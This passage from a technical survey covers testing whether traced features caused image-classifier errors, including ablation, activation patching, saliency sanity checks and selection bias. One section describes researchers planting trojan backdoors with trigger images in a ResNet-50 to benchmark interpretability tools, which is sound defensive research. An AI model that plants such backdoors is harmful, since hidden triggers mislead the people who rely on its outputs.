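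The baseline that does best overall is also only partly random. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which allows an overlap of up to 0.6 with another direction at right angles to the start. Two random directions in this layer typically overlap by only about 0.02, so training can move a direction a long way towards a real feature. Surprisingly, completely random directions are nearly as good for finding concepts, though with tens of thousands of them, some will match a concept by chance.

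Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. Their only check on a vision model compared the images that activated features of trained and random autoencoders at four depths of CLIP. Some trained features were clearer at two depths, but many remained ambiguous at the other two. They give no scores for this comparison, so it's hard to say how far the problem extends to image networks.

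Features can also disappear when the input changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, reworded sentences without changing their meaning and checked whether the same features of a TopK autoencoder stayed active. When they let 128 directions be active at once instead of 32, the rate at which rare features stayed active fell from 64.5% to 49.7%, even though the reconstructions improved. Rare features often barely made it into the active set, so a small change could push them out. An additional training objective raised the rate by about 9 percentage points. They tested only language models, but it would be easy to crop or brighten a misclassified photograph slightly and check whether the direction blamed for the error stays active.

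## Testing whether the traced feature caused the error

An attribution only estimates how much a feature contributed to the margin. To test the estimate, an investigator changes the feature by editing the activations, the image or the weights, then runs the network again and compares the new margin with the original.

### Removing the feature

The simplest intervention is ablation. The investigator runs the misclassified photograph through the network up to the traced layer, sets the feature's activation to zero or to its average over many images, and lets the remaining layers compute new logits. For a channel, this means overwriting the whole grid. For a direction of length 1, it means changing the activation vector at every position:

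new vector = old vector − (strength − neutral strength) × direction

If removing the feature turns the margin negative, the feature was necessary for the error, given everything else in that layer. In the invented example of a cat misclassified as a car, removing the channel that responds to both cat faces and car fronts lowers the margin from 0.5 to −1.5.

Removing a feature can easily correct the answer when the wrong class wins by a narrow margin. Suppose 20 features each add 0.6 to the margin and the rest of the evidence subtracts 11.5, leaving 0.5. Removing any one of the 20 corrects the answer, so each was necessary for the error, but none caused it alone. The control is to remove randomly chosen active features whose removal moves the activation vector the same distance as removing the traced feature. If many of those removals also correct the answer, the original ablation mostly shows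 that the margin was narrow.

Removing the feature in unrelated images also helps. If accuracy falls for all classes, the ablation is damaging the network in general. If accuracy falls mainly for cars, the feature probably does count as evidence for a car.

### Why removal can mislead when a feature is entangled

Removing a shared channel removes all of its meanings at once. If the network then classifies the image correctly, the channel contributed to the error, but the test does not show that the channel's double meaning was the cause. Removing one meaning at a time is more informative, but it requires a way to split the channel, such as the method Hesse and colleagues built.

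Ablation can also push activations outside their normal range. Take the earlier example in which a cat raises two channels from their background value of 2 to 3. Half the sum of the changes measures the cat, and half their difference measures the car:

| Photograph of a cat | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Cat reading | Car reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Channel 1 set to zero | 0 | 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
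| Channel 1 set to its background value | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cat direction removed | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Setting channel 1 to zero produces a car reading of −1.5, which no combination of cats and cars would produce. If the network's answer changes, the cause may be this abnormal reading rather than the loss of the cat signal. Setting the channel to a background value distorts the car reading less. Removing the cat direction doesn't distort it at all, but requires knowing that direction.

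An ablation can have little effect even if the feature matters, because other features may compensate. Suppose a network has two floppy-ear detectors and the stronger one normally suppresses the weaker one. When the investigator removes the stronger detector, the weaker one starts to respond and the class score hardly changes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work in which McGrath and co-workers found this kind of compensation in language models. To account for it, the investigator can hold the other features at their original activations during the ablation or remove both detectors together.

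### Replacing the activation

Activation replacement, usually called activation patching, takes the new value from another photograph:

1. Run a correctly classified photograph of a cat through the network and store the feature's activation.
2. Run the misclassified photograph and overwrite the same feature with the stored activation.
3. Let the remaining layers compute the logits.

To replace only what lies along a direction *v* of length 1, the investigator calculates

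patched vector = vector of the misclassified photograph + (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *v*

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are how far the vectors of the correct and the misclassified photograph extend along *v*.

If replacing the feature's activation in the misclassified photograph with its activation from the correctly classified one corrects the answer, then changing that feature alone was enough. Suppose the shared channel has an activation of 2.5 in the misclassified photograph and 1.0 in the correctly classified one. The replacement lowers the channel's contribution from 2.0 to 0.8 and car's margin over cat from 0.5 to −0.7, so the network now answers "cat". A change of the same length in a random direction should not correct the answer, and neither should an activation taken from another cat that the network also mistakes for a car.

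Replacing feature activations with those from another image keeps each feature within a range that real photographs produce, although the combination of features may still be unusual. In layers before average pooling, the cat also needs to be in the same place in both images, so a lightly edited copy of the misclassified photograph is a better source than a picture of a different cat.

Running the replacement in the opposite direction tests whether the feature is sufficient for the error. If the correctly classified cat has a fur activation of 5.0, fur contributes −2.5 to its margin. Raising its shared channel from 1.0 to 2.5 increases that channel's contribution from 0.8 to 2.0. The margin is then −0.5, so the network still classifies the photograph as a cat. The shared channel was therefore necessary for the error in the misclassified photograph but isn't sufficient to cause it in this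 one.

### Small sets of pixels that are enough

Brandon Carter (not Shan Carter, of the activation atlases), Jain and colleagues (2021) studied sufficiency in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They looked for the smallest set of pixels that keeps a network confident in its answer when the average pixel value replaces all the others. Their search masks one pixel at a time, always choosing the one whose loss reduces confidence least.

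On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, fewer than 5% of the pixels were enough on average for 99% confidence. Carter and colleagues then kept the top 5% of pixels in every test image and measured accuracy. As a control, they kept a random 5%:

| Network | Whole images | Selected 5% | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

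Four people who saw the selected pixels got only 19.2% right, compared with 10% for guessing. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network treats pixels that mean nothing to people as strong evidence for a class.

Networks trained and tested only on the selected pixels did almost as well as networks trained on full images. Carter and colleagues conclude that these pixels contain real patterns in the data. This may be partly true, but the original network's prediction guided the selection, so the positions of the selected pixels could themselves reveal the class.

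A sufficient set may not be what the network relied on in the whole photograph. One photograph can contain several such sets, and two search methods found sets in different places. The sets also depend on the network. A second ResNet18, trained in the same way, classified only 25.8% of the first network's selections correctly.

Misclassified images had smaller sufficient sets than correctly classified ones at every confidence threshold, even though the networks' lower confidence in them should have made the sets larger. Errors may therefore rest on narrower evidence than correct answers do, and some of that evidence will probably be unrecognizable to an investigator.

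### An intervention that creates its own effect

Replacing activations along a direction can produce a false positive. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network of three hidden units that returns its input unchanged. The idle unit copies the input, but the output ignores it. The silent unit is always zero, though the output would respond to it. The working unit copies the input and passes it on. Suppose the input is 1, and an investigator replaces its activations along an equal mix of the idle and silent units with those for an input of 5:

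| Unit | Weight in the output | Input 1 | Input 5 | Input 1 after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Silent | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Working | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Output | | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The two inputs differ along the mixed direction only because of the idle unit. Moving along that direction also switches on the silent unit, which changes the output to 5. The working unit hasn't changed, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the new output that the investigator had found where the network stores its input.

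Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model. In their task, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something away, and the model has to name the recipient. They used optimization to find a direction in one layer that carried information about the order of the names. Replacing activations along this direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, even though replacing all of the layer's activations removed none of it. When they took out the part of the direction that the next weight matrix maps to zero, the effect fell to 13.5%. If the direction had been genuine, taking out a part with no influence should have made little difference.

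They concede that the distinction is artificial in the three-unit network, because rotating its hidden layer's axes would swap the roles of the true and false directions. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate parts of the model, which makes the false direction harder to defend.

Their experiments on trained networks all concern language models, but the algebra also applies to image networks. A ResNet-50 turns 2,048 pooled features into 1,000 logits, so at least 1,048 dimensions of that layer affect no logit. A direction found by optimization could lie partly in those dimensions. Removing that part and repeating the test takes very little work.

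### Editing the picture

The investigator can edit the picture to change only the suspected content, for example by covering the cat's eyes, and then measure both the margin and the traced feature's activation. If both fall, the content probably contributed to the error. The activations in this test at least come from an actual picture.

When a test covers part of an image or pastes an object into it, the usual control is a patch of random noise with the same size and position, as in the tests with activation atlases. Pasting the same object into unrelated images shows whether it shifts predictions towards the wrong class in every image or only in those that already resemble that class.

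Editing an image usually changes many features, so a corrected answer doesn't show that the traced feature caused the error. Combining the edit with activation replacement can show this. If covering the eyes corrects the answer, and restoring the shared channel to its old activation brings the error back, much of the edit's effect passed through that channel. As a control, changing a random channel's activation by the same amount should leave the answer correct.

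For suspected interference, the investigator needs four versions of the picture. In the earlier example, fur and a wheel together make the network detect a beak, so a dog beside a bicycle becomes a "hen". The quantity to measure is

interaction = margin with both − margin with the dog alone − margin with the bicycle alone + margin with neither

In that example, the margin of "hen" over "dog" is 0.218 with both the dog and the bicycle, −0.6 with the dog alone, and 0 with the bicycle alone or with neither. The bicycle therefore has no effect alone but adds 0.818 to the margin when the dog is present, and this difference is the interaction. Interactions are common in networks, so the control is to put other objects of the same size beside the dog in place of the bicycle.

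### Editing the weights

A weight edit changes a connection permanently, so it affects every image. Suppose the shared channel in the cat example has a weight of 0.9 for "car" and 0.1 for "cat". Setting the "car" weight to zero changes the channel's contribution to the margin from 2.0 to −0.25, and the margin from 0.5 to −1.75. The network now classifies the image as "cat", so the connection was necessary for the error. But a car that activates the channel at 4 also loses 3.6 from its "car" logit. The edit therefore needs to be tested on unrelated images and real cars, and compared with a change of the same size to a random weight.

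A successful edit doesn't show where the error began. Hase and co-workers found that editing one weight matrix can change a fact in a language model even if the model doesn't seem to store the fact there. Makelov and colleagues suggest that the edit opens a path the model doesn't normally use, like the one through the silent unit.

A test of whether entanglement caused the error should use an edit that separates the two meanings and keeps both. One could split the shared channel with the method of Hesse and colleagues and retrain only the final layer, so it can learn separate weights for cat faces and car fronts. As a control, one could split an unrelated channel and retrain in the same way. If only the first network classifies the cat correctly, and it still recognizes cars, that would be good evidence that the sharing caused the error, but not proof, because retraining changes other weights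 too.

### Inhibition or interference

Some traces end in contributions that nearly cancel. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, studied pictures that strongly excite and inhibit a feature at the same time. They calculated activation times gradient for every unit in an earlier layer and added up the positive and negative values separately:

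excitation = sum of the positive attributions

inhibition = size of the sum of the negative attributions

If both are large, the picture probably contains something that resembles the feature and something that counts against it. For example, a duck's bill might excite a banana detector because its colour and curve resemble a banana's, while other evidence of a duck stops the detector from firing.

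Interference produces the same pattern. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to calculate the absolute values of six numbers, which requires 12 hidden units to do exactly. With 12 units, each input excited only its own output, but with 10, 8 or 6, inputs also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs. An investigator who saw this in an image network could spend a long time looking for a nonexistent banana-like object.

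Large contributions can cancel even when the feature directions don't overlap. In the two-channel example, the car reading is half of channel 1 minus half of channel 2. A picture of a cat raises both channels to 3, so they contribute +1.5 and −1.5 to the car reading, although the cat and car directions are at right angles. Such cancellation may only mean that the features don't line up with the channels.

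Hamblin and colleagues suggest that an image containing strongly interfering features should excite and inhibit many units at once. They took 20 random units from each of several layers of InceptionV1 and compared the top-ranked images for each unit. Ranking by activation gave the units almost entirely different top images at every depth, but ranking by total attribution gave units in deeper layers many of the same ones. This fits superposition, but a busy picture that strongly activates a whole layer would also give many units large attributions.

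Editing the picture is a better way to tell the two apart in a single case. If the inhibition is real, covering the parts of the duck that cause it should make the banana detector respond. If one unrelated feature supplies both contributions, no edit should remove one without the other. If several features interfere, an edit might unbalance their contributions, but what remains of the picture should not look like a banana.

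Another test is to train wider versions of the network. In a second task, an output had to respond when exactly one of two inputs was on. This calculation requires inhibition, so even a network with enough units used it, but the unrelated excitation and inhibition appeared only in a narrower network. Interference should therefore fade as the network gets wider, leaving the inhibition that the calculation requires. Because a wider network is a different network, this test provides better evidence about the kind of error than about why one photograph was misclassified.

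### Faults that researchers planted

Nobody knows the true cause of most natural errors, so a trace usually can't be checked against it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) created errors with known causes by planting 12 faults, called trojans, in a ResNet-50. They retrained the network on images that paired a trigger with a wrong label. Some triggers were small pasted pictures, such as a smiley face that made the network label any image "bullfrog". Others changed the style of the whole image, and the rest were ordinary objects, such as a fork that made the network label the image "cicada".

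They first gave 16 attribution methods images with a pasted trigger and measured how well each heat map matched the trigger's position. Most methods struggled to beat an edge detector, which ignores the network. The test evaluated maps of pixels rather than rankings of channels, but the result is poor for a fault with a known location.

Casper and colleagues then tested nine methods that generate images to reveal a trigger without access to any example of it. For each method, 100 people chose the trigger from eight options:

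| Images shown | Correct answers, average over 12 trojans |
|---|---|
| Visualizations of inner units (two versions) | 12% and 24% |
| Visualizations of the wrong class's own unit (two versions) | 12% and 37% |
| Best single method | 47% |
| All nine methods together | 49% |

Guessing would give 12.5%. The inner units are the most relevant to tracing, because Casper and colleagues chose them by their effect on the wrong class. They doubled the activation of each unit in the second-to-last layer and visualized the ten that raised the wrong class's logit most. They suspect that these visualizations did poorly because several units together usually represent a trigger, and because many of the ten had little to do with the trigger. This would be expected if features are spread over channels.

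Results varied widely around the averages. With the best single method, which adjusts an image generator's internal values to produce patches that fool the network, 98% of people identified the fork, but only 1% identified the style of a jaguar's coat. Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, so natural faults may be harder to find.

Half of the pasted and style triggers worked on only one class. For example, a green star made the network classify a wallet as an orangutan. To make the error depend on both the trigger and the class, Casper and colleagues also added the trigger to images of other classes and left those labels unchanged. This would produce a large interaction in the test with four pictures, even though the network learned the combination from wrong labels rather than through interference. A large interaction therefore can't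 establish interference without evidence about the intermediate features.

### When nobody knows what to look for

In Casper's test, people chose from options that included the trigger. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, instead tested whether explanations can expose a fault that the user doesn't suspect. They added a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to other images made it assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as clean if it assigned fewer than 10%.

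The clean networks are an important control. On X-rays of hands with the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps from four methods with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The similarity, where 1 means identical, was 0.65 to 0.81 for the faulty network and still 0.46 to 0.61 for the clean one. On photographs of dogs, it was 0.71 to 0.88 for the faulty network and 0.73 to 0.81 for the clean one, so the maps highlighted the tag about as much whether or not the network used it. Someone who saw only the faulty network's map would correctly conclude that the network used the tag, but the map would be almost no evidence for that.

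They also asked 200 people to judge from explanations whether a classifier of dog breeds was reliable enough to use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some knew about the possible signals and others didn't. The faulty network's median ratings were:

| Explanation | Signal unknown | Signal known |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
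| Concept activation vectors (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

A rating of 3 is neutral, so the explanations made people less confident in the faulty network but didn't lead them to reject it. Only people who knew about the signal and saw the results for concept activation vectors rejected it. Those vectors need labelled examples, so someone has to suspect the tag first. In separate tests without people, heat maps and concept activation vectors did poorly at detecting the blurred background, even when Adebayo and colleagues tested for it directly. The ranking of influential training images did better, since for all three signals, more of the top-ranked images contained the signal when the network was faulty.

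*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It proposes a way to compare kinds of explanation when the signal is unknown, and argues that some may be effective. Even so, the user study suggests that explanations are more useful for checking a signal someone already suspects than for discovering a new one.

### Directions that never respond

A direction from a sparse autoencoder can match a real feature almost perfectly and still not respond to it. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a single-author preprint, tested this in a small artificial network that represented 22 known features in eight dimensions. For each feature, Bal found the autoencoder direction closest to it, activated only that feature, and removed the direction. The measure of success was

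specificity = drop in the feature's output / average change in the other outputs

In a well-trained autoencoder, the median specificity was about 134, but two of the 22 directions never responded to their features, despite cosine similarities above 0.999. Each of these features had an opposite feature in the network, and the autoencoder had learned one direction for the pair. Because of the ReLU, that direction responded to only one of the two.

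Removing an inactive direction changes nothing. But when Bal added the same directions with the correct sign, the missing features' outputs rose by more than 200 times the average change in the other outputs. Adding a direction can therefore change an answer even if the autoencoder never uses that direction to represent the feature.

The abstract gives a much higher figure, up to 77% of recovered features in a poorly trained autoencoder. The 77% is 17 of 22 matched pairs, few of which had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, the paper's standard for a recovered feature. In a more tightly controlled rerun, 18 features met that standard, and 3 of them had a direction that never responded. In GPT-2 Small, with a looser standard, 1 of 7 did. The samples are small, and none comes from an image network.

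Researchers should check that a direction is active in the misclassified photograph before removing it. If it isn't, an unchanged margin is no evidence that the feature didn't cause the error, because the network may represent the feature in a way that the autoencoder missed.

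## What a single traced case can and cannot show

Suppose an investigator traces the misclassification of the cat as a car to the shared channel, removes only the channel's response to car fronts, and finds that the network now outputs "cat". Removing random features of the same size does not change the output. Evidence from one photograph is rarely stronger than this, but it supports a narrower claim than most readers would draw.

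### A ladder of claims

An investigator could be making any of four claims, each with a wider reach than the one above it:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The feature contributed to this error | An intervention on this photograph, with random features as a control |
| The feature causes errors of this kind | The same intervention on many such errors that nobody hand-picked, and on correct answers |
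| Entanglement is the reason | A change that separates the feature's meanings but keeps them all, compared with a similar change elsewhere in the network |
| The same holds in other networks | Repeats on other training runs and other designs |

One photograph can establish that a feature contributed to an error. A trained classifier normally gives the same logits for the same picture, so the measured effect of removing a feature has no sampling error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false findings in this field, makes the same point: a component's effect is well defined once the network and the intervention are fixed. But a large effect doesn't mean the error happens in that component, because other components may be able to produce the same error.

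To show that a feature matters for a kind of error, an investigator has to measure how often removing the feature corrects it. If 200 photographs of cats are misclassified as "car" and removing the feature corrects 120 of them, the feature matters for about 60% of these errors. The investigator has to define the kind of error in advance, because otherwise they could narrow "cats" to "cats facing the camera in bright light" until the rate is high enough to support the claim.

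Entanglement could cause a single odd error, so the claim about entanglement doesn't depend on the one about frequency. Testing the entanglement claim by splitting the channel and retraining takes several repeats, because comparing one retrained version with one that has an unrelated channel split would prove very little. If the answer becomes "cat" in 9 of 10 retrained versions with the channel split, and in 3 of 10 with an unrelated channel split, sharing the channel probably contributed to the error.

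Olah and colleagues suspect that similar features form in most vision models. They found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet, but they call this evidence anecdotal. It also concerns early features with one clear meaning. Even if every network learned a cat-face feature and a car-front feature, which features share a channel could still depend on chance.

### What selection does to the evidence

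An investigator usually reports the channel that explains an error best. Suppose a layer has 500 channels that have nothing to do with the error, and each has an independent 1% chance of looking like a good explanation anyway. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%

If each of 500 channels has a 1% chance of looking good by coincidence, five will on average. Real channels are not independent, which lowers the chance that at least one looks good, but even if the 500 behaved like 50 independent groups, that chance would be about 40%. Trying several layers or attribution methods raises it again.

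Researchers can guard against lucky results by choosing the channel on one set of photographs and testing it on another. A channel that looked good by luck has a 1% chance of doing so again. If five such channels are retested, the chance that at least one passes is about 5%.

A few successes are also weak evidence that an edit works on most photographs. If it works on a share *p* of them, three independent trials all succeed with probability *p*³, which is 5% when *p* is 0.37. Three successes out of three therefore give a one-sided 95% lower bound of only 37% on the true success rate. Ten out of ten would raise the bound to 74%, and reaching 95% takes 59 out of 59.

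That calculation assumes that the investigator ran only three trials. If an edit works 40% of the time, about the rate Shan Carter's team measured for patches like the baseball, three trials will all succeed only 6.4% of the time. But someone who tries ten photographs will get at least three successes 83% of the time, and a reader who sees only three successes can't tell whether the investigator ran three trials or ten.

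### Heat maps that survive the loss of the network

Selecting which case to report can make a coincidence look like a finding. A method can also produce a convincing picture that depends little on what the network has learned, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took an InceptionV3 trained on ImageNet and replaced its learned weights with random ones, working from the last layer to the first. After each step, they drew new heat maps for the same photographs.

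Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU, gave nearly the same map throughout, as did its product with Grad-CAM. These maps looked sensible because they mostly traced edges, which are in the photograph whatever the network has learned. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, so those methods passed the test.

In maps made with integrated gradients and with pixel value times gradient, the junco's outline stayed visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of layers, since both methods multiply by the image. But once they had randomized the top layers, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero if they kept the signs of the values. This change doesn't show up in a map of absolute values, although a trace depends on the signs. Ranking channels by activation times gradient could have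 the same weakness, because a very active channel may stay near the top however the later layers use it.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorized the labels of more than 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. For a handwritten zero, several saliency methods still highlighted the digit, and their maps could have been mistaken for explanations of a working classifier.

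Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of pictures may have decided the result. If a picture contains one centred object, a good map for a trained network and a map for a random one may both highlight that object, so their similarity can't be used to judge the method. They built pictures from two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one.

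This is a fair defence of guided backpropagation, though it rests on example maps that readers judge by eye. It doesn't justify trusting a plausible heat map of an ordinary photograph, where the two explanations for the similarity are still hard to tell apart. Yona and Greenfeld themselves conclude that the test may be too weak to rank methods, so passing it isn't strong evidence for a method either.

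### Findings in untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested. Testing the 500 channels without such a correction can produce false positives in the same way.

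*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the lesson to neural networks. Its experiments use language models, and its main tool is a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a property from a layer's activations. In one experiment, probes on every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, could distinguish positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing. The paper then repeated the analysis on 100 copies of BERT with random weights and calculated

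*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (number of random networks + 1)

By this standard, none of the trained layers was distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers were distinguishable.

The other layers can still contain information about parts of speech, since much of it is already present in the input and survives a pass through random layers. The comparison measures what training added, which a comparison with guessing cannot do.

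An untrained image network should behave similarly, since random filters still pass on colours and edges. If one of its channels can separate baseballs from whales, a similar result in a trained network is poor evidence that training produced a baseball detector. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. The paper cites work by Heap and colleagues, who used them to find apparently interpretable features in untrained transformers.

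Correcting for the number of tests removes the simplest false findings, and comparing the results with those from random networks exposes many of the rest. Neither helps when the measurement and the claim are about different things, as when a probe shows that a layer contains information about a property and the investigator concludes that the network uses it.

### A neuron whose meaning depended on the dataset

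A feature's apparent meaning can also come from the particular photographs an investigator uses. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's final layer. For neuron 221, the top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs, the top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and the top sentences from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

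Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have come away with a clear and confident label. To find out how general this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing how they had chosen them. The table gives the share of sets in which both annotators found a pattern:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
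| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The patterns in the top sentences were real, since random sentences rarely had any. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding one was no evidence that the neuron was special. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the layout of BERT's activation space. Similar sentences lie close together there, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to be neighbours with something in common. Each collection of text also occupies its own region.

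They also found directions with a more stable meaning. For 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose, and this held in all four of their datasets. In any single dataset the figure was between 23% and 30%, so most of the patterns found in one dataset did not hold in all four.

It is unclear how far this applies to image networks. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions in these networks look meaningful less often than single channels do. The experiment makes entanglement in particular harder to establish, because a channel whose top images show cats in one collection and cars in another looks polysemantic, but a random direction might give the same result. The second collection and the random directions are both easy to add.

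### Several explanations for one network

Interventions avoid many of these problems because they test how the network uses a feature, but they don't guarantee a single answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is 1 and rule out both being 1, or it can check separately for the first input without the second and the second without the first.

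Méloux and colleagues studied a network small enough to examine every part of it. Many different sub-networks each reproduced its output perfectly, and what the units in a given sub-network computed could be interpreted in several consistent ways. They also tested two candidate algorithms by replacing activations with those from other inputs. The network's output changed exactly as both algorithms predicted, and each algorithm could be matched to more than one part of the network.

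These explanations contradict one another and don't just differ in detail, because Méloux and colleagues fixed the behaviour to explain and the kind of explanation beforehand. Larger networks trained on harder tasks may leave less room for conflicting explanations, or more, and nobody can check every part of such networks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has an even simpler example. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is on:

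| Intervention | Output for input 0 | Output for input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Switch off A | 0 | 1 |
| Switch off B | 0 | 1 |
| Switch off both | 0 | 0 |
| Switch on A | 1 | 1 |
| Switch on B | 1 | 1 |

A alone accounts for the network's normal behaviour, and so does B alone. The two explanations are equally simple, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them. But switching on A when the input is 0 changes the output, which an explanation that mentions only B can't account for.

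Removing one channel at a time can miss the cause of an error when either of two channels is enough to produce it. Suppose a cat's eyes activate two headlight channels, each of which adds 1.0 to the margin for "car", and everything else adds −0.5. The margin is 1.5. Removing either channel lowers it to 0.5, so the network still classifies the image as "car", and an investigator might conclude that neither channel caused the error. Removing both lowers the margin to −0.5, and the network no longer chooses "car". In a large network, it is hard to know in advance which pairs or groups to remove.

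Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that more than one explanation can fit. Several can be good enough if an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or help someone change it. That standard is reasonable for correcting an error but too lenient for claiming that entanglement caused it, because an account with one polysemantic channel and another with two separate directions might predict the same answers.

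### The critics and the defence

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field relies too much on intuition. A vivid picture makes people feel they understand, whether or not it is accurate, and inspecting pictures by eye invites cherry-picking, even by honest researchers. They advise being more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels.

They object to work on single neurons because it encourages the unproven assumptions that a picture represents how the neuron behaves, that the neuron is responsible for a distinct part of the task, and that it is typical of the network. In their own experiments, networks trained with a penalty against class selectivity (how much a neuron's response differs between classes) worked about as well as ordinary ones, and sometimes better. The neurons that were easiest to label were apparently not necessary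 for good performance.

The penalty also avoided a limit of ablation. A network learns its weights with every neuron present, so removing one afterwards can't show whether the network could have learned the task without it. Similarly, training networks with a penalty on shared channels and then counting their errors would test the effect of entanglement more directly than any number of ablations.

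Leavitt and Morcos show how to turn a vague idea about selective neurons into a testable one. The same steps work for a claim about entanglement:

| Strength | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Very weak | Entangled features are at the root of misclassification |
| Weak | If entanglement matters, we should find polysemantic channels |
| Average | If the shared channel causes cats to come out as "car", removing it should reduce these errors |
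| Strong | Removing only the channel's car response should correct these errors in proportion to the size of that response, and more often than removing an unrelated response of the same size. If a spurious correlation is to blame, changing the background should correct more of them |

No result could refute the very weak version of the hypothesis. The weak version predicts only that something exists, and Leavitt and Morcos consider finding it poor evidence unless there was good reason to doubt that it existed. The strong version predicts the size of the effect and includes a competing explanation with a different prediction.

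Olah and colleagues published *Zoom In* in the same year, and it reads almost like a reply. They compare their work to early biology, when Robert Hooke's drawings of what he saw through a microscope, including the first picture of a cell, changed science even though they were qualitative. They argue that interpretability researchers could likewise study a network as a natural object and make claims about it that experiments can refute.

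Keeping the claims small makes them testable. It is very hard to say anything reliable about a whole network, but someone who understands a few connected features should be able to predict the effect of changing the weights between them.

Several kinds of evidence support the claim that some units detect curves. Images optimized to excite these units contain curves, and so do the photographs that excite them most. The units also respond to artificial curves at the expected angles. When a photograph is rotated, one unit stops responding and the unit for the next angle starts. The incoming weights implement a way of detecting curves, and later units use the output to detect circles and spirals. Researchers also used this understanding to set the weights by hand, and the resulting units behaved much like the originals.

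Leavitt and Morcos cite *Zoom In*, among other works, when they complain that many methods rest only on visualization or qualitative properties. The complaint is unfair to the article's work on curve detectors, which includes a demanding test in the form of a hand-built copy, but fairer to its work on the cat-and-car channel, for which it offers mainly visualizations. Both sides agree that a claim should be open to refutation. They differ on whether well-tested small claims will add up to an understanding of the network, though Olah and colleagues only hope that they will.

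Explaining one error falls somewhere in between, because the claim is small but the path from the photograph to the logits crosses the whole network. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that methods based on interventions now come closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard, though these methods' hypotheses are still only weakly to moderately falsifiable. For debugging, it calls for a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects and a clear criterion for failure. A channel is a stable unit within one network, but a direction from a sparse autoencoder may not be if it changes with the autoencoder's size or training run.

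### What one case is good for

One well-tested case can prove that something exists. For example, a single clear exception refutes the claim that every channel in a network has a single meaning. For a safety engineer, it may be enough to know that a handwritten note can change how a classifier labels an apple, regardless of how often this happens.

Traced cases also suggest hypotheses. Nobody would think to test igloos against clean rooms without first looking at the channel that responds to both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements for this reason, and visualizations are also most useful during exploration.

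A traced case can also save effort in later tests. If a trace ends at a channel that responds to both cat faces and car fronts, the investigator knows which photographs to collect, which channel to split and which wrong answer to expect. Testing every channel against every pair of classes would take far more data and produce far more coincidental matches.

### A protocol for going further

An investigator who wants to claim more than a contribution to one error can follow five steps.

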